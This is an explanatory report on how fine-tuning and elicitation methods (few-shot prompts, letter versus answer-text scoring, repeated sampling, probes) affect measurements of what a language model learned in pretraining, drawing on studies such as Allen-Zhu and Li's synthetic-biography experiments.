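# Does fine-tuning a language model to answer questions distort what we measure of its knowledge and capabilities?

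## Base models, fine-tuned models and what a test score measures

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and the result is a base model. During post-training, developers adjust the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) further so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Most tests use the post-trained version, and post-training can raise or lower a score for several reasons that have little to do with what the base model learned. If a model answers 60 of 100 trivia questions, people often conclude that it learned about 60 of those facts in pretraining, which is true only under certain conditions.

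### From continuing text to answering questions

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a document, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and training then adjusts the weights so that the token that did come next becomes more likely. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these single predictions:

p(w₁, …, w_N) = ∏ₜ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

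Language models learn facts in pretraining because facts help them predict text. A model that gives "Florence" a high probability after "Dante was born in" will predict biographies of Dante better than one that does not. But pretraining does not reward answering questions in itself. After the line "Where was Dante born?" a base model may well produce a second quiz question, since questions on the web often come in lists. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, had to cut off their base models' output at fixed stop strings because some of the models answered one question and went on to the next.

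The usual remedy is to turn the question into unfinished text. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) give a base model several sentences of the form "The total area of Lake Victoria is 68800 square kilometres", followed by one about another lake that stops just before the number. The most likely continuation is then an answer. This kind of prompt, which puts solved examples before the question, is called a few-shot prompt.

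Fine-tuning, which is further training of a base model on a smaller, chosen set of data, makes such devices less necessary. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the data are example prompts paired with the answers the model should give. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but mostly those in the answers. Question-answer (QA) fine-tuning is SFT on short questions with short factual answers. Instruction tuning covers many kinds of request, from summaries to computer code, and produces an instruction-tuned model. Because the example answers contain facts, SFT can teach the model new facts as well as the habit of answering.

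In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of learning to copy given ones. A scoring rule or a second model trained on human preferences rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. This mostly shifts probability among answers the model could already produce, so it affects length, tone, reasoning and readiness to refuse more directly than factual knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change the weights that hold what the model learned in pretraining, and no separate set of weights controls how it behaves.

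### How researchers began to test factual knowledge

The oldest test, the cloze test, requires no fine-tuning. A word is removed from a sentence, and the test-taker has to fill it in. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, traces this protocol to work by Taylor in 1953. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) applied it to language models on a large scale. The researchers turned database entries such as (Dante, born-in, Florence) into sentences with a gap, and counted a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing word. Their best model was BERT-large, which suited the format because Google had trained it to fill in masked words anywhere in a sentence. On about 34,000 facts covering 41 relations, it ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time on average. The figure was 74.5% for one-to-one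 relations such as "capital of" and 24.3% for many-to-many relations.

The right word was among BERT-large's top ten predictions in around 60% of cases, so the model often held some information that a count of first choices missed. Petroni and colleagues also found that rewording a sentence could raise or lower the score, and argued that their scores were a lower bound on what the models know. That is reasonable for facts that a clumsy sentence fails to bring out. But the scores are not a strict lower bound, because a model can also put the right word first through a mere association between names, as they pointed out. The 2021 review adds that prompts tuned automatically to raise the score may simply fit the test's typical answers.

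A year later, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, moved to closed-book questions, which a model must answer from its weights (also called parameters), without documents or search. They took Google's T5 models, which were pretrained to restore missing stretches of text, and fine-tuned them on questions and answers. On the TriviaQA test set, the model with 220 million parameters scored 29.1% and the one with 11 billion scored 50.1%. The researchers wrote that giving a model only the question lets one determine "how much knowledge it has stored in its parameters", which is the inference this report examines.

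Two of their results make it less clear what the score measures. When they first continued pretraining on Wikipedia sentences with the names and dates masked, the largest model's TriviaQA score rose to 60.5%. The extra training may have added facts or made existing ones easier to retrieve, and we can't tell which from the score. They also checked by hand 150 answers to another question set, Natural Questions, that automatic marking had counted as wrong. Forty were correct but phrased differently from the answer key or missing from it, and 17 were responses to questions nobody could answer without more context. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that BART, a model of similar design, had trouble retaining details and separate trouble answering questions about what it had retained.

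Experiments with GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, clearly showed that a test score depends on more than how many facts a model knows. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes tests that kept the model's weights fixed and varied only the number of solved examples in the prompt.

| Closed-book test | No examples | One example | Few-shot prompt |
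|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| WebQuestions | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| Natural Questions | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |

The weights, and so the knowledge stored in them, are the same in every column, yet the WebQuestions score nearly tripled from 14.4%. Brown and colleagues suggested that the style of the questions or answers was unfamiliar to the model and that the examples let it adapt. Anyone who had seen only the 14.4% would have badly underestimated what GPT-3 had learned. Brown and colleagues also warned that fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples may have the opposite effect, producing a high score on the matching benchmark that overstates the model's ability at the underlying task.

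### When the inference is sound

Stored knowledge is information in the weights that some method can recover, whether or not the model normally states it. Expressed knowledge is what the model states correctly with a given prompt and sampling method. Elicitation is any method of getting a model to show what it knows or can do. A test measures expressed knowledge directly, and stored knowledge only as far as the elicitation succeeds.

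If a fine-tuned model correctly answers a closed-book question whose answer is hard to guess and was not in the fine-tuning data, the fact came from pretraining. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence, because the base model may never have learned the fact, or may have learned it and then lost the ability to state it during fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's score on such questions is therefore a lower bound on the base model's stored knowledge. Treating the score as an estimate also requires assuming that fine-tuning left the model able to state nearly all the facts it had stored and destroyed few of them. If one fine-tuned model scores 60% and another 55%, we can conclude that the first base model learned more only if fine-tuning helped or hurt both to a similar degree.

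Safety testing also needs to distinguish what a model knows from what it will answer. An evaluator who asks whether a model could help someone build a weapon usually tests a version that developers have trained to refuse such requests. The model may then score low because it refuses, even though it still has knowledge that a different prompt or a little more fine-tuning could bring out.

### Five reasons for a changed score

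A base model and its fine-tuned version may score differently on the same questions because the fine-tuned version handles the format better. It stops after one answer and gives a name when the question calls for one, without needing examples. GPT-3's gains from a few examples show how much handling the format can affect a score. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at following the format. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained heavily on programming problems answered multiple-choice questions with a number from the options instead of the required letter, or embedded the answer in code.

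Fine-tuning may also raise the score by teaching the model the tested material, for instance when training and test questions overlap. The fine-tuned model then has knowledge that the base model lacked.

A score can also change because the model answers more or less readily, and the effect depends on the marking. In the competition that Khalil and Mourad entered, nearly a fifth of the items had no correct answer, such as the city of death of someone still alive. An empty reply earned full marks on those items and nothing on the rest. Under such a rule, a more cautious model gains marks on some questions and loses them on others without any change in the knowledge it stores. If blanks and errors both score zero, more caution can only lower the score.

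The last two reasons, suppression and erosion, both lower the score and look alike in a model's answers. In suppression, the fact is still in the weights but the model now says something else, while in erosion the stored fact itself is lost. Strictly, a model that declines to state a fact it stores is also suppressing it, but readiness is listed separately because it can raise a score as well as lower it, and because a refusal is easy to spot. The older term catastrophic forgetting means a sharp fall in earlier abilities after training on something new, whether the cause is suppression or erosion. To tell the two apart, researchers use held-out facts, which the base model knew and the fine-tuning data omit, and probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to test what information those activations carry.

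### A hundred questions with an unchanged average

A hypothetical case shows how these reasons combine. A base model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. After fine-tuning, it still answers 60 correctly, but it now gets 15 right that it used to get wrong, and 15 wrong that it used to get right. Suppose we could look inside the model and find the cause of each change.

| Cause of the change | Questions gained | Questions lost |
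|---|---|---|
| Handles the format better | 8 | 0 |
| Learned the fact in fine-tuning | 5 | 0 |
| Answers more or less readily | 2 | 4 |
| Suppression | 0 | 7 |
| Erosion | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 15 |

The base model stored 70 of the facts: 60 it stated correctly, 8 it failed to state in the right form, and 2 it stated too vaguely. Of the 60 correct answers after fine-tuning, 5 come from the fine-tuning data and 55 from pretraining. The score leaves out the other 15 facts from pretraining, 11 of which are still in the weights. Someone who saw only the two scores of 60 wouldn't know that the base model had learned 70 facts or that fine-tuning changed which facts the model gets right.

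Fine-tuning can leave a model's overall score almost unchanged while turning many right answers wrong and many wrong answers right. Harmon and colleagues counted these two kinds of change separately, comparing models question by question on a broad set of multiple-choice benchmarks. Such counts need a correction for lucky guesses. If a model guesses evenly among k options whenever it does not know the answer, and its accuracy is a, then about (1 − a)/(k − 1) of its answers are lucky guesses. With four options and an accuracy of 70%, lucky guesses account for 10 percentage points and knowledge for 60. After this correction, instruction tuning moved the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 from 54.5% to 55.1%, a net gain of 0.6 points that combined a gain of 11.4 with a loss of 10.8. In mathematics the model gained 19.3 points and lost 7.3, while on a pair of tasks about sports and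 films it gained 3.9 and lost 25.3.

Some of this turnover is probably noise, because the models sampled their answers with some randomness, and even the same model would answer somewhat differently on a second run. The correction removes only the effect of uniform guessing. The counts also don't identify causes. Harmon and colleagues note that a lost answer may be a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has, and that many gains probably reflect better elicitation.

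### Catastrophic interference in small networks

Researchers worried that new training destroys old knowledge long before large language models existed. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network 17 addition sums involving the number one, and then 17 involving the number two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that correct answers to the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of practice on the new ones, to 1% five rounds later, and to zero by the fifteenth round. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in networks that studied items one after another.

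This happens because such a network uses the same weights for everything it learns, which also allows it to generalise. Training on the first set of sums adjusts the weights to solve them. Training on the second set then adjusts the weights to solve the new sums, and nothing in the procedure keeps the old answers right.

A network that gave a wrong answer had not always lost what it had learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn material it seemed to have forgotten. It often needed very little practice, so some trace of the material must have survived in the weights. French adds that later work found cases where relearning was not so quick.

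It is uncertain how far these findings apply to language models. McCloskey and Cohen's network had learned only 17 sums before it was trained on new ones. McRae and Hetherington later found that if a network first trains on a random sample from a highly structured domain, later learning in that domain no longer causes catastrophic interference. Their explanation was that the network has already captured the domain's regularities, so new items resemble what it has learned and disrupt little of it. A base model, pretrained on a vast amount of language, is much more like their pretrained network than like McCloskey and Cohen's.

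## Measuring a base model's knowledge without fine-tuning it

To tell whether fine-tuning distorts a measurement, we need another measurement to compare it with. Researchers can test a base model in several ways without changing its weights, but each method has its own errors.

| Method | What goes in | What counts as knowing | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot question | A question or unfinished sentence, with no examples | The right answer in the continuation | Understates |
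| Few-shot prompt | A few solved examples, then the question | The right answer in the continuation | Understates less; the wording can give answers away |
| Many-example prompt | Dozens of bare pairs, such as names and birth years, then a new name | The right completion, or the right choice from a long list | Understates if the model misses the pattern |
| Answer likelihood | The question with each candidate answer in turn | The right answer is the most probable | Overstates if the wrong candidates are weak; understates if the right one is long or oddly worded |
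| Multiple choice by letter | The question with labelled options | The right letter is the most probable | Understates in small base models; lucky guesses push the other way |
| Repeated sampling | The same question many times | At least one right answer | Overstates, because guesses count |
| Probe | Internal activations for a question and a candidate answer | A trained classifier picks out the right answer | Overstates if the classifier relies on other clues; misses what a simple classifier can't read |

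### From a question to a list of examples

A base model often fails a zero-shot question for trivial reasons. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, prompted the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with "Peter Grünberg was born in", and it continued with "Munich in 1939 and obtained". This includes the birth year, but would be marked wrong in a test that requires the year to come first. When the prompt began with two sentences giving other people's birth years, the model answered "1939" immediately. It did so even when the years in those sentences were false, so the examples seem to convey little beyond the form of the answer.

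Examples can also correct a bias towards one answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen3-0.6B, could tell if 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half of them did. The model answered yes every time and scored exactly 50%, although its preference for "yes" over "no" was usually stronger when the conclusion was valid. Adding four solved examples to the prompt lowered that preference for all the conclusions until it was centred between yes and no, and accuracy rose to about 82%. The examples hardly improved how well the preference ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones. The base version also answered yes to nearly everything, so fine-tuning had not created the bias.

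Few-shot prompts can also overestimate a model's knowledge, because their wording can hint at the answer. Wu and colleagues point to an earlier study of the relation "position held", in which "is elected" worked better than "has the position of". The word "elected" rules out answers such as "professor" without the model having to recall anything. Researchers who try many wordings and keep the best one are likely to choose one that contains such a hint.

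Wu and colleagues therefore removed the wording altogether. Their prompt for a subject x consists only of other subjects and their answers, separated by spaces:

x₁ y₁ x₂ y₂ … xₙ yₙ x

For example, the prompt "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" requires the model to infer from the pairs that the answer should be a birth year, and then supply Einstein's. The content of the examples matters in this kind of prompt. Llama 2 gave Grünberg's birth year correctly after four true pairs, but not after a single pair, nor after four pairs that included false years or people unfamiliar to the model.

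Accuracy rose with the number of pairs and then levelled off in a test on 900 facts about the birth years of Nobel laureates. Models that scored lower needed more pairs, and the researchers used 50 for every model. They also gave Mistral 7B a list of 200 pairs and replaced 40 of them. Replacing them with invented people barely changed the probabilities of the true answers around them, but giving real laureates false birth years lowered those probabilities sharply. The list therefore has to be accurate, but the model doesn't need to know everything on it.

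Wu and colleagues scored the completions in two ways. The first checked whether the text the model produced contained the right answer. The second checked whether the model assigned the right answer a higher probability than each of 99 answers to other questions about the same relation. The averages below cover four models and 12 relations.

| Prompt | Answer appears in the text | Answer chosen from 100 |
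|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 45% | 71% |
| Mined from text by machine | 32% | 50% |
| Many examples, no wording | 61% | 78% |

The lead over prompts written by people shrinks from 16 points to 7 when the model no longer has to produce the answer. Much of the advantage in the first column therefore seems to come from making the expected form of the answer clear. The 78% may somewhat overstate what the model knows, since a model can sometimes rule out most of the 99 alternatives without knowing the fact, for instance from the language of a name.

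According to Wu and colleagues, a model that completes "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin" has linked Berlin to Germany as Paris is linked to France. The completion doesn't show that the model connects this link with the English word "capital", and the model might fail a question that uses the word. Across the 49 models tested with this method, nearly all the instruction-tuned versions scored lower than their base models.

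### Choosing a letter or scoring the answer text

Many benchmarks are multiple-choice. A tester can score each option by the probability of its text as a continuation of the question, usually by adding up its tokens' log-probabilities. Every extra token lowers this sum, so short answers have an advantage. A two-token answer with a probability of 0.5 at each token has an overall probability of 0.25, while a four-token answer with 0.6 at each token has only 0.13, even though each of its tokens is more likely. Testers can correct for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens or characters. They can also subtract the answer's log-probability without the question, so that common phrases don't score higher just because they are common. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared these corrections on 15 base models. Dividing by the number of characters worked best for all 15 on one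 benchmark, and subtracting the answer's own log-probability worked best for all 15 on another.

The alternative is to list the options in the prompt as A, B, C and D and compare the probabilities of the letters. Gu and colleagues describe this as unnatural for a model that only continues text, and say that smaller base models need the version that scores the text of each answer. Lee, Jung and colleagues ran both versions on 22 models in *Models Know Models Best* (2026). The table shows results for two base models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, most with four options.

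| Base model | Solved examples | Score by letter | Score by answer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0 | 67.4% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 10 | 37.9% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0 | 91.9% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 10 | 91.8% | 79.1% |

With ten examples in the prompt, the small model picks the right answer text 70% of the time. Its score on the letter test with the same number of examples would suggest that it knows little school science, since guessing alone gives about 25%. But the model can answer by letter, because it scores 67% on the letter test without examples. Something about a prompt full of lettered examples seems to lower its score, and we can't tell what from these results.

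The larger model does better on these questions when it answers by letter, probably because it can compare the options. When a test scores each answer's text separately, the prompt leaves out the alternatives, so an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense. Scoring by answer text works better on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage. Without examples, the 8-billion-parameter base model scored 25% by letter, which is chance, and 78% by answer text.

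Letter scores can also reflect a bias toward one letter. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024) reports an extreme case in which GPT-2 was almost always right when the answer was A and almost always wrong otherwise. On a test whose correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, such a model scores about the same as random guessing.

These choices affect how much more one base model seems to know than another. Gu and colleagues collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion got 59.4% and 60.2% when scored by answer text, but 67.6% and 78.6% when scored by letter.

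### Asking the same question many times

A model that answers wrongly once may answer correctly on another try. If the right answer has probability p on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model has no idea which record label signed a singer and guesses evenly among 20 labels. In 16 tries, it will name the right label at least once 56% of the time, so counting a fact as known after one right answer is too generous. But if the model has stored the answer and gives it a probability of only one in 10,000, even 1,000 tries will produce it less than 10% of the time. A stricter rule is based on how often the right answer comes up, and some researchers use this to sort facts into known and unknown before fine-tuning.

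In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 instruction-tuned models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. Among answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. But the token may itself be a clue. The researchers note that someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it.

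To test this, they paired questions with the same type of answer and gave the model each question with the first token of its own answer, then with the first token of its partner's. They matched the two tokens for how likely the model had found them, and used only questions where the correct token was not among the model's leading candidates. The four models they tested continued more confidently after the correct token in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if the token were merely a clue. So the models had stored something about many of these answers, but the preference is modest, and the share of errors that the hint corrects probably overstates what they knew.

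Letting a model reason before it answers can also reveal more of what it knows. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models failed to recall 26 to 34% of facts when they answered directly, and 11 to 12% when they reasoned first.

### Hidden knowledge and how to count it

All these methods depend on the model's output. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models hold facts that the output does not reveal, and they needed a definition of knowledge that would apply equally to outputs and to internal activations. Theirs starts from a scoring function S, which uses the model to give every candidate answer a number. Knowledge of a fact is then the share of pairs, each made of one correct and one plausible incorrect answer, in which the correct answer scores higher:

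K = (pairs where S(q, correct) > S(q, incorrect)) / (all pairs)

The full definition averages this over different wordings of the question. A value of 1 means every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. An external scoring function can use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal one can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal function gives a clearly higher average K than every external one.

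One of their examples shows the calculation. The question was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of giving this answer | Score when asked if it is correct | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 (lowest) | 0.980 | 0.465 |
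| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs, and K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. When answers are scored by the model's probability of giving them, "Volvo" beats three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so K is 3/8. When the model judges each answer in turn, "Volvo Buses" beats three and "Volvo" beats two, so K is 5/8. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", but ties don't count. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so K is 1. Because K depends only on the order of the answers, it doesn't reflect that the probe scores both correct answers below 0.5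 and would have rejected them as a yes-or-no judge.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and had another language model grade them all. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

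For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. But for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it, so repeated sampling would suggest that the model didn't know the answer. The share was 7.2% when the researchers also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%.

No experiment can try every external function, so none can fully meet the definition. Gekhman and colleagues tried three, with one wording per question and no solved examples in the prompt. The gap might be smaller with a better prompt or larger with a better probe. They also chose instruction-tuned models because those are the ones people use. The 40% figure therefore doesn't describe base models, and we can't tell from it whether fine-tuning created the gap.

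### Whether a probe finds the answer or learns it

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions, after removing any that overlapped with the test. The probe is a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted activations, and training it on some people's spouses can't teach it whom a different person married. This rules out the simplest form of the objection that a probe learns the answers in training instead of finding them in the model. Halving the training set made little difference, which also suggests that the probe was not picking up facts gradually.

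A probe might also learn general signs that accompany right answers, which is a harder objection to dismiss. If researchers make up the wrong answers for training, the model will usually find them improbable, and the probe may learn to detect improbability. If the wrong answers come from questions the model can't answer, the probe may learn to detect that the model is unsure. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained only on questions that the model answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one generated by the same model. K compares answers to the same question, so a probe also can't raise it by detecting how hard the question is. These precautions are sensible, but the researchers did not measure how much difference they made.

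Villuri and colleagues measured what else a probe can pick up in their task of judging whether conclusions are valid. They report the chance that the probe ranks a valid conclusion above an invalid one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe on Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.96. When they removed the premises, which made it impossible to tell whether a conclusion followed, a probe still scored 0.82. Much of the probe's success therefore came from the conclusions themselves, since a negated sentence often sounds less plausible. But some of it did depend on the premises. When the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with the roles swapped, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them.

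In another control, the model had to judge where an ant ended up after a series of moves. The wrong positions were the right positions from other items, so the answer alone did not reveal whether it was correct. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe scored 0.58. It would have scored higher if it had been producing the signal itself rather than reading it from the model. But when models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

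Villuri and colleagues also argue that most so-called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. For Qwen3-0.6B, the model's preference for "yes" over "no" scored 0.89 at ranking the conclusions, compared with 0.96 for the probe. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.98 and 0.99. The small model's bias towards "yes" made its answers less accurate.

This does not overturn the results of *Inside-Out*. A constant bias towards yes leaves the order of the answers, and therefore K, unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues also included a very similar score, from asking the model whether an answer was correct, and the probe still beat it. However, their prompt used the letters A and B for correct and incorrect. Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary letter labels could almost completely reverse a larger model's ranking, so the letters may have weakened the external score.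 The tasks also differ, since Villuri and colleagues tested reasoning from premises in the prompt, while *Inside-Out* tested recall of facts from the weights. Some knowledge is probably hidden from the output, but how much is uncertain.

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the activations contain some information, which the model may not use. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the right answer and another to predict the model's own choice. The first was right more often than the model, and the second was often more than 90% accurate. The activations evidently contained both the right answer and the wrong one the model went on to give.

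### No neutral reading

We have no outside standard for judging which of these methods is right. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) tested 26 base models with 2 billion parameters each, which differed only in their training text. Two defensible scoring methods ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders. Qian and colleagues preferred methods whose scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and kept the models in a stable order. By those criteria, prompts with five solved examples worked better than prompts with none. Using the text of the answers worked better than using their letters for the small models, and the advantage was smaller for larger ones. But they acknowledge that a method can meet all three criteria and still measure something narrow. Comparing the results with the training data would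 help, but according to *LUMOS* (2026), studies that test outputs or use probes rarely make that comparison.

A comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version should at least use the same method for both, but some benchmarks use different ones. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in more than 100 languages, scores base models by the likelihood they assign to each answer and fine-tuned models by the text they write, so any difference between their scores mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of the method.

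Testing the base and fine-tuned models with the same method is still not enough, because fine-tuning can change how well the method suits the model. On ARC-Easy with ten examples, Lee and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of the small Llama 3.2 scored 74.3% by answer letter, against 37.9% for the base model. By answer text, it scored 68.1%, against 70.0%. The letter scores alone would suggest that instruction tuning nearly doubled the model's knowledge of school science, and the text scores alone that it slightly reduced it. Tuning most plausibly taught the model to handle lettered options and left its knowledge of science about the same, but we need both comparisons to see this.

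## Question-answer fine-tuning as a test of stored facts

Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on some questions and tested it on others. This method shows what a base model has learned only if fine-tuning gives it access to the facts it stored in pretraining. That is hard to check in a real model because nobody knows exactly which facts its pretraining text contained, or in what form. A model that can answer where Abraham Lincoln was born may have learned it from a biography or from the same question on a quiz page. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem by inventing the facts and controlling all of the model's training text.

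### A hundred thousand invented people

They generated 100,000 fictional people with unique names and gave each person six attributes: a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the city of the employer's headquarters. They drew the first five independently at random, so knowing a person's university doesn't help predict their employer. A model that has not learned a person's employer can only guess among 263 companies. The headquarters city depends on the employer and is easier to guess, because always answering "New York" would be right 13.7% of the time.

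The experiment had three steps:

1. They pretrained a model from scratch on biographies of all 100,000 people and nothing else. Each biography had six sentences, one per attribute, always in the same order. A program built each sentence from one of about 50 templates. The person's name appeared only in the first sentence.
2. They fine-tuned the model on six questions about each of 50,000 people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?"
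3. They put the same six questions to the model about the other 50,000 people, and counted only exact answers as correct.

Splitting the people this way helps distinguish extracting facts from the biographies and repeating memorised answers. For the first 50,000 people, the model can reproduce answers it memorised during fine-tuning. For the other 50,000, it was trained on their biographies but not on questions about them, so apart from lucky guesses, a right answer has to come from the biography. Fine-tuning also taught the model the question-and-answer format, so an unfamiliar format can't explain a wrong answer.

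### One biography or five

The main model, which had 124 million parameters, had memorised the biographies after going through them 540 times. Given the text leading up to an attribute, it predicted the attribute's first token correctly more than 99% of the time. After full fine-tuning, it correctly answered nearly all the questions about the first half of the people, but only 9.7% of those about the other half.

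The 9.7% average is pulled up by birth dates, which always came right after the name. Accuracy on them was 33%, which accounts for more than half of the average, so accuracy on the other facts was lower than 9.7%. A model with 682 million parameters, trained on the biographies 1,350 times, also failed.

Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the pretraining text and kept the amount of training the same.

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy for the other half |
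|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five orderings of the same sentences | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

All five versions of the text contain the same facts. Giving each person one biography in a random order made the collection more varied but did not help. The training text had to present the same person's facts in several arrangements.

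### Where the model stores an employer

To explain the difference, Allen-Zhu and Li ran biographies through each pretrained model, before any fine-tuning on questions, and trained a probe to predict the person's employer from the activations at different points in the text. In the model that had seen one biography per person, the probe was right about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. In the model that had seen five reworded and shuffled biographies, the probe was almost always right from the first point they tested, before the text had mentioned any of the attributes.

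The first model had apparently learned something like "a person born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, who studied Communications at MIT, works for Meta". When the biography never changes, this rule predicts the next word as well as a rule based on the name, so pretraining doesn't favor the name-based rule. When the model sees the biography with its sentences in different orders, the text before the employer varies, and the name becomes the most reliable clue.

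A question gives the model only the person's name, so Allen-Zhu and Li trained a second probe on sentences that contained only a name. Across the sets of biographies, the probe's accuracy closely tracked the fine-tuned model's accuracy on questions.

Fine-tuning does not repair this. Training on the question about Anya's employer can link her name to Meta, but it provides no information about anyone in the other half. To answer questions about those people, the model would need a general way to recall an employer from a name, and in pretraining it learned to recall the employer only with the help of the preceding sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Accuracy improved only slightly, which they took as evidence that the model had not just forgotten the biographies during fine-tuning. The probes are stronger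 evidence, since they detected the problem before the question-answer fine-tuning began.

The employer still counts as stored knowledge, because the model supplies it when given the first four sentences of the biography. A wrong answer after QA fine-tuning therefore does not show that the model never memorised the fact. A few-shot prompt would probably fail too, since its final question also identifies the person only by name. If a fine-tuned model and a prompted base model both miss a fact, that is weak evidence that the fact is absent.

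This also affects comparisons between base models. Two of the models in the table had memorised the same facts about the same people, and one scored ten times as high as the other. A gap between two real models may likewise reflect how varied their pretraining text was.

Only some of the people need varied biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities alone. Accuracy for the original people, who each had one biography with its sentences in random order, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding text from Wikipedia and books instead of celebrities did not have this effect in a similar test. Whether a model can state a fact about an obscure person therefore depends partly on how it learned similar facts about other people.

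The type of model matters too. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a masked-word model like BERT on the biographies, it did well on birth dates and majors but struggled with the other attributes, even when the training data included reworded biographies. If the text says "Bellevue, WA" and only "WA" is masked, the model can predict it more easily from the city than from the person's name, so training does little to connect the place with the person.

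### Questions in the pretraining data

Allen-Zhu and Li found another way to make the facts extractable. In mixed training, the model is trained from the start on everyone's biographies and on questions about half of the people. Even with one biography per person, it correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. On more natural biographies written by Meta's Llama model, it correctly answered 77.7%. When the questions were introduced only after pretraining, the figures were 9.7% and 10.0%, respectively.

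The model learned in an unusual order, starting with the answers to the training questions and then the biographies of the people those questions were about. It learned the other people's biographies later, and then began to answer questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li compared this to a student who studies to pass the test by starting from past exam papers and looking up the answers in the textbook. The training mix favored this order because 80% of the text was questions and answers. A larger share of questions generally led to better results.

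*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with three models of 2.8 to 4 billion parameters, already pretrained on ordinary text. The researchers trained them on one biography for each of 10,000 invented people. Training on the biographies and questions together gave over 38 percentage points more accuracy on new people than training on the biographies first and the questions second. The models stored the biographies well under both procedures, so the difference was in how well they retrieved the facts.

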